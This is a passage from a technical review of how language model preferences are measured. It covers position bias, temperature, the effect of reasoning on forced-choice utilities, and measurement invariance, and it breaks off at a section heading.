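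Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that many models have a stronger bias than that. They offered models two identical portfolios and measured how unevenly the models split probability between the two labels. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average imbalance was equivalent to one label getting 87% of the probability, or a b of about 1.9. For Qwen 3 14B, the equivalent b was more than 7. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because choosing between identical portfolios makes no difference. But the bias could also affect pairs that are merely similar, and a utility scale with hundreds of outcomes has many of those.

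With logprobs, the solution is again to average log-odds instead of probabilities. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) extends this to any number of options. If an option's logit is the sum of a term for the option and a term for its position, and each option appears once in every position, then position adds the same total to every option and the bias cancels exactly.

With counts, a researcher often can't take this average, because ten identical answers give an estimated probability of 1 and infinite log-odds. A better approach is to keep the two orders separate and include a position term when fitting the utilities. In *OSCAR*'s calculations, a fit with this term recovered the judge's true sensitivity. Without this step, the Swait and Louviere test could also indicate different preferences in two datasets that differ only in temperature.

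### What temperature experiments have found

In most experiments, temperature has little effect on the order of a model's preferences. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the fitted means at different temperatures correlated at more than 0.99 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. However, correlation doesn't measure changes of scale, and would be 1 even if every utility had doubled.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a larger temperature sweep in which Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits and in five deployment contexts. The model answered 20 times per pair, in balanced orders, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and once per pair at 0. At every lower temperature, the rankings had an average rank correlation of at least 0.976 with those at 1, and countries moved by no more than 0.54 places on average.

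In the same experiment, lower temperatures may have increased the scale of the fitted utilities. The researchers ran 60 statistical tests at each temperature to see whether the deployment context affected the model's choices. Of these, 22 were significant at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 to 31 at lower temperatures. Larger log-odds would make the same differences easier to detect, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

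*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared a temperature of 0 with the temperatures that vendors recommend. None of its eleven models had significantly different scores between the two settings on either of the benchmark's two axes. The models kept nearly the same positions relative to each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. This is good evidence that temperature rarely changes which of two models scores higher on a questionnaire, but it is little evidence of how temperature affects the distances between outcomes' utilities within one model.

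Studies that measured the strength of preferences found larger effects. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) simulated consumers choosing between brands of diapers and compared how often the model chose each brand with the brand's average token probability. Over 1,000 runs at a temperature of 1, the two measures gave nearly identical market shares for Pampers, the dominant brand. At lower temperatures, the sampled choices overstated Pampers' share, as the formula for direct answers predicts.

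*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) measured how reliably a model picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell by about 25 units for each unit of temperature between 0 and 1.5, and the researchers put the probability of a real decline above 98%. For a Claude model, which they could test only up to a temperature of 1, the estimated slope was about 3. But that experiment could reliably detect only slopes of 36 or more, so it could have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The researchers warn that the same temperature setting may not mean the same thing at different providers.

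*PriceBench* (2026) studies how models choose between hotel-style bookings. When one check raised the temperature to 0.7, the effect of price for Gemma 3 4B kept its direction but became stronger, which the paper describes as a change in scale. The added noise should have weakened the effect. Position bias could explain the increase, because at a temperature of 0 it completely hides any weaker preference, and some sampling lets that preference show. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

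More sampling doesn't always reveal a preference. *PriceBench* also rescored five models at temperature 0.7 that had almost always picked the option in the same position. Four still did. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, did so less consistently, but price explained very little of its choices, and the paper concludes that sampling had only added noise to its position bias.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), six model judges showed about the same amount of position bias at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. If the judges were already close to deterministic at 1, lowering the temperature would have changed little. For one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, averaging several sampled scores raised the correlation with human ratings on one benchmark from 0.22 to 0.31. According to the paper, the average recovers fine differences that are lost when only the most likely score is used.

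Temperature has less effect when a model states its preferences as numbers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, where the model wrote a probability for each flight destination, doubling the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the average probability of the top destination only from 0.176 to 0.164. Doubling the temperature would halve the log-odds of a direct choice, but it doesn't directly rescale a number that the model writes down. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found no significant effect from lowering the temperature or top_p to 0.2. The generated preferences remained more evenly spread than those of real people.

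These experiments support comparing rankings across moderate differences in temperature. They give much less support for comparing exchange rates or ratios of utility differences, because none of them tested whether order-averaged utilities keep their proportions.

### Known and unknown temperatures

When two datasets use different but known temperatures, direct answers are easy to convert. Multiplying the log-odds by the temperature gives the log-odds at a temperature of 1. For example, a probability of 0.90 measured at a temperature of 0.7 corresponds to 0.82 at a temperature of 1.

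The researcher has to convert the probability for each order separately before averaging. Suppose a published dataset contains only the averaged probability for a pair, 0.520 at a temperature of 0.5. If d is 0.5 and the position bias b is 2, the average at a temperature of 1 would be 0.553. If there is no position bias, it would be 0.510. The published average fits both cases, so the researcher can't convert it to a temperature of 1.

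Nor can conversion recover distances from saturated counts or from answers at a temperature of 0.

If a provider fixes the temperature at an unknown value, the researcher can't convert the log-odds, but for direct answers, rankings, ratios and exchange rates are still usable if the fit includes a position term. The unknown temperature divides every log-odds by the same number. Like κ, it therefore affects only the overall scale, which choice data can't determine anyway. However, the researcher can't tell whether a difference in decisiveness between two models comes from their logits or their temperatures.

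Running both models at a temperature of 1 doesn't put their utilities in the same units. Buchanan and Foster found a 38-fold range in κ among models that all ran at 1. A model with larger logit gaps will behave more decisively, which may matter to its users, but this doesn't show that it cares more about the differences between outcomes.

An unknown temperature is a bigger problem if it changes during an experiment. If a routing service sends some requests at 0.5 and others at 1, the answers reflect utilities on two different scales, and fitting them together will distort the results even without position bias. A researcher can reduce this risk by repeating a few pairs throughout data collection and checking that their choice probabilities stay stable.

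None of these conversions works for reasoned answers, even at a known temperature, because the setting also changes which traces the model writes.

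## What changes when the same model answers with and without reasoning

A hybrid model has the same weights whether reasoning is on or off, so if its choices change when a researcher changes that setting, the cause can't be a difference between generations. Reasoning can strengthen a preference or reverse it. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time when it answers directly and 85% of the time after reasoning, it has the same preference but chooses x more consistently. If it picks x only 40% of the time after reasoning, it now prefers y.

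### Seven-step ladders of outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (June 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind. It takes outcomes from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property. Claude's instructions gave the example of changing a "poor-quality generator" to an "excellent generator". The seven versions of each outcome form a ladder, with the original on the fourth step.

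GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed three tests. In one test, GPT-5.5 had to put the seven shuffled steps into the intended order. A weaker test checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 ladders clearly passed it. Another 115 had inconclusive results, and the researchers kept those that passed the other tests, so some steps may differ in more than one way.

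Each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other categories, ten times in each order, giving about 420,000 answers per model. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement produces a curve of seven win rates. A model with coherent values should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one, so the curve should never fall. *Strict monotonicity* is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall.

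The researchers also ran a Jonckheere–Terpstra test on each curve to check for a statistically significant trend across the steps. Six models answered both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
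| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The researchers conclude from the first two columns that reasoning makes a model's values more coherent, and that it matters more than model size. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 without it. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps a model use an evaluative structure it already has. GLM-4.5 is an exception on the first measure. On the second measure, the results went in the opposite direction for all six models, which showed fewer significant trends when they reasoned.

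### How much of the gain is saturation

Two programs with no preferences can get very different scores on strict monotonicity. One that always answers "A" would score 100%, because every win rate would be exactly 0.5 and a flat curve never falls. A program that tosses a coin for each answer would score about 0.2%.

A curve that is flat at 0 or 1 also passes. If a model picks the comparison statement over every version of an outcome, all seven win rates are 0, and the curve gives no evidence about whether the model distinguishes between the steps. Reasoning could therefore raise the score just by making choices more consistent. Suppose a model picks the ladder's outcome with probability 0.95 at every step. With 20 independent answers per step, the curve passes only 1.6% of the time, because random variation in the counts usually makes it fall somewhere. If reasoning doubles the log-odds, the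 probability rises to 0.997 and the curve passes 72% of the time, even though the model still doesn't distinguish between the steps.

Several results suggest that this happened. The researchers report that win rates were typically near 0 or 1 and that the average curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat in both modes. Yet Opus with reasoning had the highest monotonicity of all 16 configurations. Of its curves, 80.1% never fell but only 58.0% had a significant trend, so at least 22% never fell and had no significant trend. Without reasoning, that share was at least 12.5%. Across the 16 configurations, monotonicity and the share of curves with a significant trend have a correlation of −0.54, although both are supposed to show that a model responds to the steps.

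Saturation can't explain all of GPT-5.4 Nano's gain, however. Without reasoning, only 25.3% of its curves never fell, so at most 25.3% could both never fall and have a significant trend. With reasoning, 58.2% never fell and 76.8% had a significant trend. Those shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the curves met both conditions. The share that met both, and so genuinely rose, therefore grew by at least 9.7 percentage points, out of Nano's total gain of 32.9. The same calculation is inconclusive for the other five models.

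Held-out prediction is also evidence that saturation isn't the whole explanation. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs, using the step and the comparison statement to predict the model's choices, and tested it on the other 20%. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the regression gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer in which the model picked the ladder's outcome than to one in which it didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

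Some comparison statements are easier to beat than others, so the regression can achieve a fairly high AUC without the step labels. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the labels 200 times and measured the AUC again. The last column below shows the improvement from using the real labels as a share of the gap between the shuffled AUC and a perfect score of 1.

| Model | AUC, reasoning off → on | AUC with shuffled steps, off → on | Share of the possible improvement, off → on |
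|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.854 → 0.943 | 0.615 → 0.679 | 62% → 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.933 → 0.954 | 0.675 → 0.705 | 79% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.913 → 0.939 | 0.729 → 0.717 | 68% → 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.942 → 0.961 | 0.759 → 0.757 | 76% → 84% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.891 → 0.953 | 0.526 → 0.656 | 77% → 86% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.942 → 0.952 | 0.698 → 0.693 | 81% → 84% |

By this measure, the steps predicted choices better with reasoning than without it in all six models, including GLM-4.5. If reasoning had only flattened the curves, the steps should have predicted choices less well. But the result is weaker when the shuffled AUC is subtracted from the real one. That difference grew in four models, shrank in Mini and Nemotron, and barely changed on average.

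The AUC can also rise because a model chooses more decisively, even if its preferences stay the same. If a model picks the ladder's outcome 70% of the time in half the pairs and 30% of the time in the other half, even a perfect regression has an AUC of only 0.70, because the individual answers are partly random. Doubling the log-odds raises that limit to 0.845. The prediction results therefore show that choices made with reasoning still depend on the steps, but not that the underlying values are more coherent.

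The researchers also defined two measures that would help settle the question, but their results tables include neither. One estimates whether random variation could explain a fall in a curve, and the other counts only statistically significant falls. A simpler test would be to drop every curve whose seven win rates are all 0 or all 1 and recalculate monotonicity in both modes.

### Differences in prompt, temperature and output limit

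The runs with and without reasoning in *Incoherent Values?* also used different prompts, as described earlier, and may have differed in temperature. *Incoherent Values?* states that all trials used a temperature of 0, and its appendix lists 0 for every configuration, including the reasoning runs. But OpenAI's API rejects a custom temperature for GPT-5.4 at any reasoning effort level except "none", and the reasoning runs used "high".

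Requests with the listed settings should have failed. Most likely, the researchers or their software left out the temperature, so the GPT-5.4 models reasoned at the default of 1. Opus 4.6 probably also reasoned at 1. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports that Anthropic's API forbids a temperature of 0 with extended thinking, and the requests to Opus went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that could have dropped the setting.

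At a temperature of 0, ten calls with the options in the same order mostly return the same answer, but the trend test counts them as ten independent answers. Suppose a model answers "A" for the first six steps of a ladder, whichever order the options come in, and then picks the seventh step in both orders. Only one of its answers has changed, but the trend is significant, with p at about 0.005. Some of the significant trends without reasoning may therefore rest on very little evidence, which weakens the case that reasoning flattened the curves.

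A higher temperature in the reasoning runs would add random drops to the curves. This should lower the monotonicity score, so the higher temperature can't explain why the score rose.

The output limits are more worrying. With reasoning on, the limit was 150 tokens for GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, 200 for GPT-5.4, and 3,000 for Opus, Nemotron and GLM-4.5. The three models with short limits gained 17 to 33 points of monotonicity, while the other three changed by +4.1, +2.1 and −8.8, a slight fall on average. All the large gains therefore come from one model family, run with limits that seem very tight for high reasoning effort.

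If the limits covered hidden reasoning as well as the reply, they would have cut off some answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, GPT-5.5 used an average of 84 reasoning tokens per dilemma at medium effort, with a standard deviation of 63. A limit of 150 tokens would cut off some of these traces, though probably not most. The GPT-5.4 models did generate much more text with reasoning on, judging by the cost of the full-size model's run, which was $593 with reasoning and $62 without.

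The researchers excluded answers that their software couldn't read, without reporting how many. If most of these came from close calls, the curves would make the models look more decisive than they are. Repeating the GPT-5.4 runs with a limit of 3,000 tokens would show whether the gains remain.

The results by topic also call for caution. The researchers found that reasoning helped most where models were already fairly coherent. For GPT-5.4, monotonicity rose from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. However, religion has only one ladder, so its increase is just one more curve out of 30. Life and species has four ladders, and its outcomes may also beat most of the comparison statements at every step, which would make their curves especially easy to saturate.

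The study provides less evidence about whether reasoning changed what the models prefer. When choosing directly between steps on the same ladder, the models picked the better version at least 94% of the time with or without reasoning, so the direction of these easy preferences didn't change. The researchers did not compare how each model ranked the 100 original outcomes with and without reasoning, which would be the most useful comparison for someone comparing utilities.

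### Risk aversion with prompted reasoning

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment separates direction from decisiveness more clearly. In a supplementary test, Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. They estimated three parameters for each model, which together give the log-odds of choosing portfolio A at a temperature of 1:

log-odds of A = α + κ [(μA − μB) − β (RA − RB)]

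Here μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, and R is its risk, measured as the squared standard deviation plus the squared return. β is the model's dislike of risk, which determines which portfolio it prefers. κ is a scale that determines how decisive that preference is. A positive α indicates a position bias towards the first option, labelled "A".

| Model | κ, direct → reasoned | β, direct → reasoned | α, direct → reasoned |
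|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.17 → 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.38 → 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.72 → 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.30 → −1.14 |

With reasoning, all four models became more decisive, although κ hardly changed for Gemma. Risk aversion fell by almost half in Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma and Qwen. As a result, Gemma moved from third most risk-averse, behind Llama, to first.

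The change in β is large enough to reverse some choices. Suppose Llama chooses between a portfolio with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10, and one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30. With the β estimated from its direct answers, the safer portfolio is worth 4.8 points and the riskier one 2.5. With the β estimated from its reasoned answers, they are worth 5.3 and 6.8. Without position bias, Llama would pick the safer portfolio 52% of the time when it answers directly, and the riskier one 57% of the time when it reasons first.

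Position bias would far outweigh that difference in practice. Based on the estimates from answers with reasoning, Llama would pick the riskier portfolio 95% of the time when it came first and 9% of the time when it came second. Position bias grew in all four models and changed direction in Qwen. Greater decisiveness alone doesn't explain the growth, because α grew faster than κ. In Llama, α increased 15-fold and κ less than fivefold. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the models' explanations may rationalize the bias instead of correcting it.

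The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because changing the wording of the prompt also changes β, even without reasoning. Across three wordings of the direct question, β ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091 in Llama and from 0.0043 to 0.0114 in Ministral. Both models' estimates with reasoning fall within those ranges, so the changed instruction could account for them. Gemma's and Qwen's estimates with reasoning fall slightly outside their own ranges.

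The estimates of α are also sensitive to which portfolio pairs are used. With a different selection, Qwen's α without reasoning was −0.97 instead of 0.30, so the change in α's sign with reasoning may not mean much.

The other reason is that the appendix omits standard errors for the reasoned estimates and the number of traces per question. If Buchanan and Foster read the final logits after a single trace, their estimate of κ could be too high, because it would leave out any disagreement between traces. This could also explain part of the increase in α.

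### Other choices about risk and time

Prompted reasoning also changed the direction of a preference in a much older model. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens (a made-up currency) in a month and a larger amount later. They varied the delay between the two payments from one month to three years and the annual interest rate from 5% to 200%. They told GPT-4 in one version of the prompt that it didn't need to explain its choice, and in the other to think step by step and explain its decision.

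GPT-4 became more patient when it explained its choices, though it remained less patient than people in earlier studies. Its discount rate depends on how much larger a later payment must be for the model to value it the same as an earlier one, so a simple change of scale would not affect the rate. The experiment collected 13,860 explained choices across 22 languages at a temperature of 1, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual answers. But the wording changed along with the reasoning and may explain some of the difference. GPT-4 was also an ordinary chat model with no training in long hidden reasoning.

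*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared risky choices in models such as Qwen3 with their built-in reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, the probability of choosing a gamble was often almost unrelated to how much better its expected value was than the alternative's. With reasoning, and no attempt to influence the models' emotions, the curves fitted to their choices were consistent with valuing gains almost in proportion to their size.

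Reasoning appears mostly to change how decisively the model chooses. If a model's choices without reasoning hardly depend on the value of the gamble, researchers can't tell much about its attitude to risk, so they have no clear preference to compare with its choices after reasoning. Someone who treated the nearly flat curve of choices against value as a preference might wrongly conclude that reasoning had given the model new values.

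Prompts still influenced the models when they reasoned. When the prompt introduced fear, reasoning models often became extremely risk-averse, and Qwen3-8B almost never gambled. The prompt caused this change in direction, not the switch to reasoning.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studies reasoning and conversational models by fitting separate parameters for a model's attitude to risk and its decisiveness, along with parameters for loss aversion and for how the model distorts probabilities. If a study reports only how often models choose the gamble, readers can't tell whether reasoning made a cautious model less cautious or more random.

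### Moral dilemmas

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. The prompt was the same in both modes, which removes one of the main problems with the ladder study. Each model answered each scenario three times per mode, and the study compared the majority verdicts.

| Model | Scenarios with a different verdict | Scenarios with a different ethical framework | Average reasoning tokens |
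|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Verdicts rarely changed direction between modes, such as from permissible to impermissible, and some of the changes were probably random. Even within one mode, a model's three answers disagreed on up to seven scenarios. If a model had a two-thirds chance of giving one verdict on each of seven scenarios, two sets of three answers in the same mode would produce different majorities on about three of them. Claude's and Gemini's results are consistent with reasoning having no effect on direction, but DeepSeek and Qwen changed more often than this noise would suggest.

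Gemini's figure may also understate the effect of reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that turns reasoning off completely, so the study compared minimal reasoning with low reasoning.

The models changed the ethical framework they named, such as utilitarian or deontological, more often than they changed their verdict. A model can reach the same verdict for a different stated reason, which forced-choice utilities would not show. But because there were six frameworks and only two verdicts, random variation would also change the framework more often.

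The study reports that reasoning brought the five models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed when answering directly. The average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Selection could explain part of this increase. Some of those scenarios were included because one model happened to give an unusual majority verdict, and a second measurement would tend to show less disagreement even without reasoning. Selection could also help explain why the models disagreed, once they reasoned, on four of the 79 scenarios where all five had agreed. A second run without reasoning would show how much of each change to expect by chance.

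With only three answers per scenario, the study can't measure decisiveness well. A model that moved from a 95% to a 70% chance of calling an action permissible would usually give the same majority verdict, but its fitted utilities would change considerably.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined scenarios in which a model can put protecting a particular subject ahead of the physical consequences of each action. Several models answered the same 285 prompts four times at each of their reasoning settings. More reasoning did not consistently make them choose protection more often. Sol, one of OpenAI's models, chose it more often at "xhigh" effort than at "high", while Anthropic's Sonnet changed little between its two settings.

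In a separate test, inserting reasoning that prioritized protection made the protective choice more likely. The content of a reasoning trace can therefore change which option a model chooses, even when a longer trace has no consistent effect. When comparing two models, matching the number of reasoning tokens would not be enough if one model tends to reason about duties and the other about outcomes.

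### Political attitudes

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave Qwen models the Political Compass test, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic axis and a social axis. The researchers varied the wording and persona in the prompt, and matched each run with reasoning to a run without it that had the same model, persona and wording.

The results were less spread out with reasoning. The median ratio of the standard deviation with reasoning to the standard deviation without it was 0.56 on the social axis and 0.85 on the economic axis. The area of the ellipse around the results shrank by about half.

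This is a change in consistency: a smaller ellipse means that a model's position depends less on how the researchers ask. The ratios don't show whether the center of the ellipse moved (direction) or how strongly the model favors each answer (decisiveness). A model that picked "agree" with a probability of only 0.6 under every wording would still have a stable position.

Lower sensitivity to wording would help anyone fitting utilities, because fewer differences between datasets would come from small changes in the prompt. However, the researchers attribute the difference in sensitivity to the two protocols as a whole and do not claim that hidden reasoning alone caused it.

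### Prompted and trained reasoning

These studies use two kinds of reasoning. Buchanan and Foster prompted models to explain themselves in the visible reply, as did Goli and Singh. The moral, political and protection studies used the built-in settings of models trained to reason. *Incoherent Values?* used both kinds, turning on built-in reasoning and also telling the model to reason in its reply.

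There are good reasons to expect built-in reasoning to affect answers differently from asking a chat model to explain its choice. Rewarding correct final answers in training encourages reasoning models to check their work and change course. A chat model that has to explain a choice may settle on an option early and then justify it. This would fit the larger position bias in Buchanan and Foster's results, because a model that initially leaned towards "A" would go on to list its advantages. But training on problems with correct answers may do little to reduce position bias in a choice between two acceptable portfolios, so built-in reasoning could have the same weakness.

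Qwen 3 8B appears in two of the studies, which allows a rough comparison of prompted and built-in reasoning. Prompted reasoning roughly doubled its scale in the portfolio experiment. In *Sparks of Rationality*, built-in reasoning also made choices more responsive to differences in value. Both kinds of reasoning therefore seem to make the model more decisive, though the tasks differed. The comparison does not show whether they affect risk aversion in the same direction.

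A researcher could test this by giving Qwen 3 8B the same pairs under three conditions: a direct answer, a prompted explanation with built-in reasoning off, and built-in reasoning with an instruction to reply only "A" or "B". The direct and built-in conditions could use the same prompt, so any difference would come from the reasoning setting. Comparing the prompted explanation with built-in reasoning would show whether older chat models, which can only be prompted to explain their answers, are a reasonable substitute for models trained to reason.

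## Whether direct and reasoned answers measure the same thing

When a model's choices change with reasoning, the utilities from its direct and reasoned answers could still measure the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers measure the same temperature, or they could measure different things. Psychologists have this problem when they compare questionnaire scores from two countries. They check for *measurement invariance*, which means that the questionnaire relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. Without it, a difference in scores may come from the questionnaire rather than the people.

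### Same structure, same scale, same bias

For a forced choice, we can write the log-odds of picking x over y when x comes first as:

log-odds = b + k (ux − uy)

Here ux and uy are the utilities, k is the scale and b is the position bias. Measuring one model with both direct and reasoned answers gives a separate set of these numbers for each. Invariance can then hold to three degrees, which correspond loosely to what psychologists call configural, metric and scalar invariance.

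| What stays the same | Data that pass | Data that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: one set of utilities fits both kinds of answer, though k and b may differ | Shared utilities predict new pairs as well as separate ones do | Some preferences reverse, or the ratios between utility differences change |
| Structure and scale: k is also the same | After correction for position, a 70–30 split stays at about 70–30 with reasoning | Splits become consistently more or less lopsided |
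| Structure, scale and bias: b is also the same | Equally valued outcomes produce the same share of "A" in both modes | The lean towards one position grows, shrinks or changes sides |

To compare rankings or exchange rates, direct and reasoned answers need only have the same structure, but to compare decisiveness they also need the same scale. A researcher should collect the direct answers twice, because even two batches of them won't agree perfectly. Reasoned answers fail a test only if they differ from the direct answers by more than the two batches differ from each other.

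By these tests, prompted reasoning changed the bias and usually the scale in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment. The evidence was unclear on whether it also changed the structure.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Researchers often compare two sets of utilities by correlating them. A correlation is unaffected by changes of scale and can be high even when the structure has changed.

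Suppose a model assigns utilities to saving 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people in each of two countries, and each tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility. In its direct answers, one life in the second country is worth ten in the first. In its reasoned answers, lives in both countries are worth the same. The exchange rates differ by a factor of ten, but the two sets of eight utilities have a correlation of 0.91. Extending the list to a million people in tenfold steps raises the correlation to 0.97, although the exchange rates differ by as much as before. A list that runs from kayaks to asteroid impacts will also produce high correlations, because its utilities cover such a wide range.

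*LLMs Contain Multitudes* found this pattern in real models when it changed the task around the question. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The categories of outcome stayed in broadly the same order, but rankings within some categories varied substantially, and exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

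Language can have a similar effect. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 dilemmas in English and in the original language of the test. Choice probabilities moved by about 0.20 on average, and each model reversed its choice on two to six dilemmas. The paper nevertheless concludes that the "relational structure" of the results stayed intact, but that structure isn't a reliable guide to what a model prefers in a particular dilemma.

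### The case for direct answers

Buchanan and Foster treat a one-token choice as the model's default preference, meaning what it picks when its instructions leave a tradeoff open. They compare it to System 1, the fast, intuitive mode of human thought. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, adds that developers train models to hedge when users ask about values, and that a forced choice gets around the hedging. One could extend this argument to reasoning, since trained caution can also affect the answer through the trace. The direct answer may therefore show a leaning that is hidden in the reasoned one.

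A result from economics also favors direct answers. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed that we can't tell from choice frequencies alone which option a noisy chooser values more, unless we assume something about the noise. Suppose that 60% of a model's traces make A look better by 1 point, and 40% make B look better by 3 points. The model picks A 60% of the time, even though B looks better by 0.6 points on average.

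For people, response times can solve the problem, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. Researchers who have the logits for a direct answer don't need response times. As Buchanan and Foster point out, they can see the scores, so they don't need to guess the shape of the noise. For reasoned answers, the length of the trace might stand in for response time, but researchers would first have to show that traces get shorter as preferences get stronger.

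The weakness of this view is that the default is partly a habit of picking a certain letter. Buchanan and Foster presented pairs of portfolios to seven open-weight models in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of the subset where the portfolios had equal estimated utility.

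Training also shapes direct answers, so they aren't more sincere just because they come before any written justification. Developers train chat models on whole replies, including the first token. If training has taught a model to say that all lives count equally, the effect can appear in the logits for "A" and "B" as easily as in a reasoning trace.

### The case for reasoned answers

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* let its models reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. It argues that this is more realistic than a one-token reply, which keeps the model from engaging with the task. People often let a model reason when they use it for a consequential decision, so its reasoned choices are the ones that affect them. Reasoning also lets a model account for factors that a one-token reply can't reflect, such as how many people each outcome affects.

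In people, thinking about reasons doesn't always lead to better choices. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster chose differently from the others, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. A language model has no later satisfaction to compare its choices with, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether a reasoning trace corrected the model's first answer or made it worse.

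A request to choose between two one-sentence outcomes is artificial whether or not the model reasons first, because a deployed model that reasons is usually in the middle of a long task, with instructions, documents and a user. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* repeated its experiments with one-token answers and found the same qualitative patterns, so the surrounding task affected both direct and reasoned answers.

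### The case against a single underlying value

The third position is that the procedure helps create the preference it records, so neither kind of answer reports a value that was already stored. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the form of the question influences what they construct. This view came from results such as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's 1971 finding that many people who chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win still put a higher price on the unlikely one.

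Critics of *Utility Engineering* made a similar objection to forced choice. A person who thinks both options are absurd will still tick a box if the form requires it, and we learn little from the tick about what they would do. The usual defense is that an indifferent model will split its choices evenly, and the fitted utilities will represent this indifference correctly.

However, a model with no settled preference isn't necessarily indifferent. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of stated and revealed preferences (unrelated to the 2025 paper of that name about answer tokens), let 24 models reply "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave these replies between 48.2% and 100% of the time when stating their preferences. A model that would have said "depends" may still pick the same option 19 times out of 20 when it has to choose, and its utilities will then show a strong preference.

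The critics also found the question ambiguous. The prompt by Mazeika and colleagues describes the options as "observations about the state of the world". A model could take this to mean which piece of news is more welcome, or which outcome it would bring about if that meant forgoing the other. News that doctors saved 1,000 people in Iceland from a rare disease also implies that 1,000 people there had the disease. A model that writes a reasoning trace has room to settle on one reading before it answers, which it lacks when it answers directly. If the model reads the question differently in the two modes, the structure of its utilities could change even though its values haven't.

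Asking the question without any context doesn't avoid the problem. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, models also compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". With no surrounding task, all five models ranked Global North countries higher relative to Global South countries than they did on average across the five contexts. Each model's answers to the bare question are therefore near one end of its range of answers instead of in the middle.

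The effect of reasoning depends on the question format too. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which studies social bias, found that prompted reasoning significantly strengthened models' preferences when they compared options directly, but usually had little effect when they didn't. If reasoning simply brought out a considered view, we would expect a similar effect in both cases. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single stable utility in dollars could produce a model's numerical judgments.

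Mazeika and colleagues accept that judgments vary with framing, and cite this as a reason to record probabilities instead of single choices. But they average these probabilities over the two orders of the options, not over the many tasks in which a model might face the same choice.

Some results hold even when the procedure changes, however. No change of order made Buchanan and Foster's models choose a clearly worse portfolio, and the broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same in every context in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. The evidence best supports a moderate version of the third position. Large differences in utility belong to the model, in the sense that they persist across procedures, but many small differences and most exact ratios depend on how the researcher asked.

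### Several orderings in one model

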